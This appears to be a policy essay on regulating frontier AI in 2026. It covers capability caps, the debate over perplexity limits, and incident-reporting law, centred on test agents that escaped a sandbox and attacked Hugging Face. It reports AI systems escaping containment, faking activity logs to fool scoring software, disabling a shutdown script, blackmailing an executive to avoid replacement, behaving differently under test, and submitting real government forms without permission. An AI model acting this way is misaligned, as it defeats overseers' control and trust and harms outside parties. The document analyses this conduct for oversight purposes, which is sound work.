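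Much depends on whether the AI Office will ever tell a developer that its limit on acceptable risk is wrong. In December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far only asked the two companies for information and was assessing their replies.

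## Proposed legal limits and the problem of measuring loss-of-control risk

The EU code of practice lets each developer set its own acceptance criteria for risk. Some scientists and campaigners want governments to set limits instead. Their proposals range from bans on particular behaviors, such as self-replication, to a ban on building superintelligence. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a cap on how capable models may become. Enforcing any of these limits would require a reliable way to detect violations, and critics doubt that one exists.

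### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

A red line bans a specific act or outcome, whatever its benefits. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter released at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Its organizers' examples included self-replication and systems that people cannot shut down immediately.

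Read literally, the words "able to" in the Beijing wording ban a capability, and models may already have much of it. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into component skills such as renting a server and copying model weights. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. It still struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running. A law would have to specify how many of these skills a model may have before it becomes illegal.

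The alternative is to ban the behavior, so that a developer breaks the law only when its model copies itself without permission. This is easier to define. In the May case, the model copied files from a server but not its own weights, so the developer would not have broken this law. But the evidence of a breach would usually come from logs, after the copy existed, and a fine would not delete a copy running on a rented server in another country.

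The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it. Advocates of a halt argue that because a model's behavior emerges from automated training rather than hand-written code, nobody can find and correct a dangerous goal as they would a bug in ordinary software.

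A company cannot know before a training run whether the result will be superintelligent, and finding out afterward would be too late. Plans for enforcing a ban therefore tend to rely on measuring computing power. The largest training runs need a lot of electricity and thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors could locate and count. This works only if dangerous models continue to need that much computing power.

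### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September 2026 that labs would soon be unable to keep scaling responsibly at full speed because none had good enough ways to align and monitor its models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

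On November 22, Pachocki (2026) suggested a number to base such a standard on in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They wanted a limit even for AI with good intentions, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

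The proposal is still far from law. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

### What perplexity measures

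Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads the start of a line of code and has to predict the next three tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the tokens that actually come next. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its cube root, 1/4, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

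A better model might give each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. The two models in the example have losses of about 1.39 and 0.69. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test text, which is code from its own systems. If OpenAI also uses natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.

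Pachocki chose this measure because, he argued, a model learns most of its abilities by learning to predict a huge body of text, and surprising new capabilities mainly come from getting better at it. The score therefore tracks general ability without anyone having to guess which skills to test. It also works regardless of how much of the research AI systems did themselves. Pachocki said he did not know what the next capabilities would be and that current tests might miss them. He also expected the main methods of auditing models to get worse as models improve. He therefore proposed that developers agree not to cross a limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

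Perplexity also has practical advantages. It changes smoothly as models improve, while many benchmarks became useless once models mastered them. It can also show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.2, roughly the distance from GPT-4o to Pachocki's window, would take about nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one. However, OpenAI acknowledged that its test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the apparent acceleration was a measurement artifact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

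Comparing companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. In the example, the first model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64. If another company's software split the same passage into six tokens and its model gave it the same probability, the perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2. The score would halve although the prediction was no better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that correcting for this was easy. They are probably right, since a rule could measure uncertainty per character of text. But every company's models would also have to be tested on the same text, and none could have been trained on it.

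### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

His main objection was that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies train a model in two stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and then reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. Perplexity covers only the first stage. Kaplan compared the losses that OpenAI had published with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

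| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A legal limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Reinforcement learning has also become a larger part of training, and *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that, on balance, it now uses more computing power than pretraining. Beam, a recent model, was pretrained for under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500.

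Kaplan's examples come from a few models, but a broader estimate supports him. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Epoch AI finds that the overall frontier has advanced 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024. If Ivanov's ratio held there, models under a strict cap would still gain about 7 points a year, roughly the gap between o1 and o3. Ivanov doubts that the ratio would hold for the leading companies, especially once a cap had left them no other way to improve.

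Kaplan also argued that a developer could game the limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, explains that some changes to training can make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Davidmanheim thought pretraining perplexity was harder to game than most measures but agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score would be easy. A company that wanted to stay under a cap would have a motive to lower its score, whereas the usual worry about benchmarks is that companies inflate their scores.

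The last drawback was that a law limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments and, according to 凤凰网科技, had evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Researchers are still working out why this happens. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make misaligned traits more common, because qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

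These objections defeat a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed one. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the model's capability score after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the labs. These additions also have weaknesses. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can distort its index by optimizing for particular benchmarks. An auditor can catch a company that cheats on an evasion test, but may not notice if the model deliberately underperforms.

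### Why the risk is hard to measure

Current laws use computing power as their measure, and the latest evidence makes that measure look worse. On December 4 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes reinforcement learning. Most of that year's Claude models therefore fell below the threshold in California and New York, though the largest may still have exceeded it.

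McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, the same figure the EU uses, although it expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. A lower threshold helps a disclosure law much more than a ban, because including a harmless model in a disclosure law adds little burden, while a ban at 10²⁵ would forbid many models that nobody considers dangerous. backslashN warns that if strong models need so little computation, treaties that depend on finding large clusters of chips may soon miss them.

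Better measures of capability would still reveal little about what a model tends to do. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of problems to solve and set up a script to shut it down partway through. o3 disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 disabled the script in 7. Its ability was the same in both versions, but the added instruction made it disable the script less than a tenth as often. A law that banned models with a tendency to resist shutdown would have to specify which version of the test counts, and real users would give instructions that neither version covers.

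A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes an experiment in which a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it, and also learned a damaging secret about him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, other differences between them might explain part of the gap. Even so, a regulator who saw only the second group would have badly underestimated the danger. Perplexity mostly avoids this problem because it depends on the probabilities a raw model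 gives to a fixed text, but it does not measure the model's tendencies.

A model can pass every test and still be dangerous. Suppose the company in the May case retrains its model and runs 100 new sandbox tests without an escape. If the model's true rate of escape is 1 in 1,000, there is a 90 percent chance that 100 tests will find nothing. If the company then gives the model 10,000 bugs to fix every week, it can expect about ten escape attempts a week. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 tests without an escape, and to show that it is below 1 in a million, about 3 million.

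That arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model cannot tell the two apart. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a new training method reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a range of tests. But the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert actions less likely. The improvement may therefore be smaller in real use.

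### Does poor measurement rule out a ban?

Opponents of a ban argue that lawmakers should not forbid a level of risk that nobody can measure. This is a strong objection to a numerical limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance of losing control, because neither the company nor a court could tell whether a model met it. But the law often forbids risky conduct without measuring the risk exactly. Many American states, for example, define reckless driving as willful disregard for safety, with no numerical threshold, and a driver can be guilty without hitting anyone.

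American merger law is a closer comparison because it deals with predictions. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Judges apply it before a merger has done any harm, using conflicting forecasts from economists. They surely get some cases wrong, but legislators have not concluded that every merger should be legal. The evidence about AI is weaker, since economists can study thousands of past mergers and nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control. That is a reason for caution about banning models. Releasing them also calls for caution, because a court can break up a company after a bad merger but may have no remedy for a model that has escaped for good.

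When tests of a model's risk are inconclusive, whether it can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to show that a model posed an unreasonable risk, so with inconclusive tests the state would have lost and the launch would have gone ahead. A legislature could instead put the burden on the developer, as US law does with drug companies, which must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. Inconclusive tests would then keep the model off the market. Poor measurement is therefore an argument against a ban only if the state has to prove the risk.

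There are good reasons to place the burden on developers. They know the most about their models, can pay for further tests, and profit from a release. They would also have a reason to improve the science of testing, since better tests would be the only way to get a product approved. Under a disclosure law, by contrast, a company gains little from a more rigorous test, and the result may embarrass it.

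The main difficulty is proving that a model is safe. Drug companies can meet their burden of proof because clinical trials work reasonably well and drugs do not act differently in trials. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume AI development after a pause, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If nobody can show that a frontier model is safe, a duty to prove safety in effect bans every such model. Supporters of a superintelligence ban may accept that result for the most powerful systems. A legislature that wants some new models released would have to set requirements that developers can meet, such as a fixed number of sandbox tests by outsiders and a working shutdown procedure.

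Opponents can reply that a list of required tests gives false assurance. A model could pass every test and still be dangerous, and customers might trust it more because the government had approved it. The company would also have a reason to train its model to pass the listed tests. These are real drawbacks, but they do not clearly favor disclosure, because a published report of clean test results can mislead people in the same way. A government approval would probably mislead them more.

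Arbitrary enforcement is a more serious worry. With no accepted measure, two officials could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. An administration might approve its friends' models and delay its critics', and bias would be hard to prove in court when the standard is a matter of judgment. Large companies could also afford more tests and lawyers than small ones. Requiring approval before release at least spares companies a penalty for guessing wrong. Published reasons and a right of appeal would make favoritism easier to spot, but decisions could still be inconsistent, particularly when only a handful of companies build such models and each new model differs from the last.

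Some bans avoid much of the problem of measuring risk because they apply to a developer's conduct. A law could forbid running a model under test on computers connected to the company's main network. It could also require a version of the waiting period suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a lab that has trained a model that advances the frontier does not use it for AI research for a set number of days. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks over similar concerns. An inspector could check a waiting period against the company's computer records without knowing how dangerous the model is. Somebody would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, and the delay would improve safety only if the company used it to look for problems and was prepared to act on what it found.

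## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January 1, but a state official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

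### The break-in and its disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company. The agents reached the internet anyway, concluded that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, and broke in.

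OpenAI dated the incident to July 7–13, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers whom the company allowed to investigate. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. By July 29, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added a short update, Fortune (2026) reported. The outside researchers published their findings on August 26.

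California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. If OpenAI learned of the break-in between July 16 and July 21, a report would have been due by August 5 at the latest, and the company had disclosed the break-in publicly by then. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it noticed irregular activity in May. If that activity was part of the same incident, the deadline could have passed before the Hugging Face break-in.

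### California's four categories

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) compared the event with SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. It found that three of the definition's four categories did not apply because each requires actual harm.

The break-in would not have counted as theft of model weights even if the agents had copied some, because that category requires death or bodily injury and nobody was hurt. The known losses were far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. Loss of control describes the event best, since OpenAI did not control agents that were attacking another company, but this category also requires death or bodily injury. An earlier draft of SB 53 counted property damage, which might have been enough.

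That leaves deception. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and must do so outside a test designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but they could not tell from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence is now stronger. Greenblatt wrote that the agents tried to trick the test's scoring software into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. Mission Local reported that they faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI could still argue that its models were deceiving a scoring program, while the statute covers deceiving whoever monitors the model. That distinction is weak if people relied on the faked logs.

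Sources disagree about the second element. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The exclusion fits an earlier test of Anthropic's Mythos much better, because a researcher in that test challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back.

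The third element is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena considered the incident a long way from mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and they noted that most improvements in AI models increase the possible consequences of what agents do. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the break-in involved both. Whether it showed an "increased" risk depends on prior expectations, and SB 53 does not specify whose. Someone who had trusted the sandbox would raise their estimate of the risk much more than someone who already expected such models to escape.

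### "Did not meet the threshold"

On August 10, a California State Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, testified that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

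Snow's answer is reasonable given the facts public at the time, but he gave it 16 days before the outside researchers published their evidence about the logs, which bears directly on the deception category. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and a court, not Snow's office, would decide what the definition means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the hack and sued OpenAI in November. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, are more guarded than Snow and write only that no breakout so far has "clearly" met the bar. Still, it would be hard to punish a company for not filing a report when the office that would have received it says none was due.

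Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. An office that receives no reports cannot easily tell whether there were no incidents, whether companies judged that their incidents did not qualify, or whether they ignored the law.

Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that, under the definition, a company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and what that implies about a future catastrophe, before it has any duty to report. An investigation should answer those questions after a report. For example, the public learned of the faked logs only through an inquiry that OpenAI chose to allow.

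### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because several "pathways" could trigger its requirements. New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed and then replaced, used a list of incidents similar to SB 1047's.

| Law | Closest category | Further condition | Was a report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
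| SB 53 (in force) | A model deceives its developer | The deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | No, according to the state |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A model acts without a user's request, or technical controls fail critically | The incident demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Arguably |
| Original RAISE Act (replaced) | The same two | The incident provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Probably |

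Wiener is right about the categories. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and a sandbox that lets hundreds of agents attack an outside company has failed critically. Neither bill would have required anyone to prove deception or wait for an injury.

The further condition is a bigger obstacle than Wiener suggests. Critical harm in SB 1047 meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the incident itself had to increase the risk of it. Read literally, that wording fits a theft of weights better than an escape, because a thief who has the weights can do harm that was impossible before. An escape during a test mostly reveals a danger that already existed, and the risk may even fall afterward if the company repairs its sandbox. The RAISE Act avoided this problem by requiring only evidence of an increased risk. A judge might well have ignored the difference, but OpenAI's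 lawyers would have raised it. Wiener's claim is therefore plausible but far from certain, and a similar claim about the original RAISE Act would be easier to defend.

Both bills set a 72-hour deadline for reporting. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 21, its report would have been due on July 24. Under either bill, the 72 hours could have started earlier, as soon as the company knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so the irregular activity in May might also have mattered.

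SB 1047 might have helped in ways unrelated to reporting. It would have required reasonable care and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. A good auditor might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but the bill did not guarantee that the first audit would take place before July.

The laws that take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027 use California's definition, so a similar break-in would raise the same doubts there.

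### Was the event reportable in the EU?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during tests. According to Euronext, Commission officials said both companies had informed them before the incidents became public.

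Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in is disputed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the event was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it, because the attack caused none of the harms listed, such as death or serious harm to property. The Commission states in its guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

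The case for reporting is stronger for OpenAI than for a company that refused to sign the EU code of practice, because signatories promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches. A break-in at another company seems to be a clear example of one. Hugging Face could also describe the compromise of its systems as harm to property.

Neither argument works when an agent goes where it should not without breaking into anything. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic voluntarily reported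 the episode to the government. Under the EU definition, it would probably count as a near miss at most, although the model had taken real actions without permission for months.

In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv described this as a failure to follow EU reporting rules, but noted that the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

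### The research exemption

OpenAI could also argue that the Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market (MLex, 2026), since both its agents and Anthropic's got out during tests. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

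The Commission maintains that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pretraining run. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release or use. The reference to development would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this probably does not help the Commission much, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and OpenAI had planned a closed test.

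The defense may also fail for one of the two models OpenAI named. OpenAI called only the more capable one "pre-release", which suggests that the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released. If so, an exemption for unreleased models would not protect OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the dispute would depend on what each model did. That may be hard to establish because hundreds of agents worked together.

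The Commission's reading serves the purpose of the law better. Developers switch off safeguards during tests, so a rule that applied only after release would not cover the period when a model is most likely to escape. But a court could reasonably hold that the testing exemption applies as written, and that lawmakers have to close the gap. According to MLex, lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act needs an update for this reason.

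Even if the Act applies, the usual remedies are poorly suited to this case. The AI Office can ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, which achieves nothing if the company never released it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until the company fixes the safety problem.

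### The EU investigations

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

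The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open them that month or in January, and that it also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations based in the EU. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Treating them this way would let the Commission avoid arguing over whether a break-in is a "serious incident", because the duty to assess risk does not depend on how much harm followed, but the Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption.

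### What the public learned only because companies chose to tell it

Nearly everything the public knows about the break-in comes from voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI admitted responsibility and later published a technical report. OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

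The researchers' inquiry produced the most useful public evidence about the agents. For example, it found that within four hours the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on the test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. The researchers also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The researchers agreed to examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, so the inquiry left out the irregular activity that OpenAI had noticed in May. At OpenAI's request, they also did not investigate how effective its safeguards were, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the report but told Mission Local that it hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures", including what the company knew and when. Lawmakers need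 that information most, because they can regulate a company's conduct much more easily than a model's behavior.

In its own technical report, OpenAI describes plans to strengthen the security of its research network, expand monitoring and centralize its response to incidents. It also states that the guardrails in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. The outside researchers had agreed not to examine safeguards such as these.

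SB 53 would not have filled these gaps. Arnold and Llerena note that existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary, and in California that report is confidential. The public therefore learned far more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures than it would have from a mandatory report. Opponents of reporting laws could fairly cite this.

OpenAI handled another case very differently. When it discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta report. OpenAI later apologized and said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street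 Journal* asked for comment. Voluntary disclosure also puts companies that report incidents at a disadvantage, because they attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. In July KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that their competitors' silence did not prove that those companies had had none.

### Proposals to widen reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, offers the most comprehensive set of repairs. It recommends requiring companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its owner. Hugging Face's experience supports making agents traceable, since the company fought off an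 attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. Companies would also have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had fixed them. To encourage early and candid reports, governments would test safe harbors, which protect a company from some of the legal consequences of what it admits.

Requiring companies to report near misses is the change most likely to prevent harm. Had OpenAI reported its irregular activity in May, officials could have asked about its test environments two months before the attack on Hugging Face, though they would still have needed someone able to judge the answers. A duty to report within days of discovery does little good when discovery takes months. The RubyGems escape also happened in May, but Euractiv described it in September as recently discovered.

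Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how informative a report could be. Companies would report unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone could show deception or loss of control. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice while it deals with an incident and provide the details later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. An agency would have the power to adjust the list and to investigate. This would produce many unimportant reports, but a short confidential notice takes little work, and the agency could drop categories that prove uninformative.

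METR wants independent researchers to look for root causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior, and to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, so it also suggests narrower initial inquiries.

Eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of agent hacks, OpenAI asked California on August 21 to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It also asked the state to make developers monitor those models for potentially serious incidents and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's definition of these incidents, which covers conduct that could bypass "a third party’s security controls" and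 compromise that party's confidential information.

The monitoring requirement is valuable because companies cannot report what they do not notice. But the definition is narrow. It covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the visa applications, which bypassed no security controls. In the invented case from May, the model copied files from its own developer's server. OpenAI's amendment would not have applied because no third party was involved, even though a model escaping inside its developer's network may be the best warning a regulator could get.

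Critics also suspected OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, said the new requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if they eventually applied to more companies. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. The objection is weaker while most of SB 53 applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Kimura agreed that the protections might be needed anyway. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

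California does not appear to have made the change in 2026. The legislative session was almost over when OpenAI published its request. Newsom's September 30 announcement of new AI laws, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), highlights rules on workplace surveillance, medical decisions, digital watermarks and gene synthesis. It also mentions a stronger AI Transparency Act, a separate law about identifying AI-generated material. The auditing bills Newsom signed earlier that month did not change what companies must report. On November 30, Fischer and Presta still described SB 53's definition as narrow and its deadline as 15 days.

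Federal officials moved faster, though without a statute. In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Hoefer reports that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped.

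New York may be able to widen reporting duties soonest. From January 2027, its new AI office can require large developers to provide additional information, without waiting for legislators to amend the definition they copied from California. The office could use that power to ask for reports of near misses during testing.

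## Enforcing published promises: the complaints and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Office of Emergency Services thought OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in, but on November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the break-in. Much of his case concerns what OpenAI had told the public about its safety practices. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had already accused OpenAI twice that year of breaking commitments in its published safety policies. If such cases succeed, disclosure laws will restrict conduct more than they seem to, because companies may have to keep the promises they publish.

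### How a promise becomes binding

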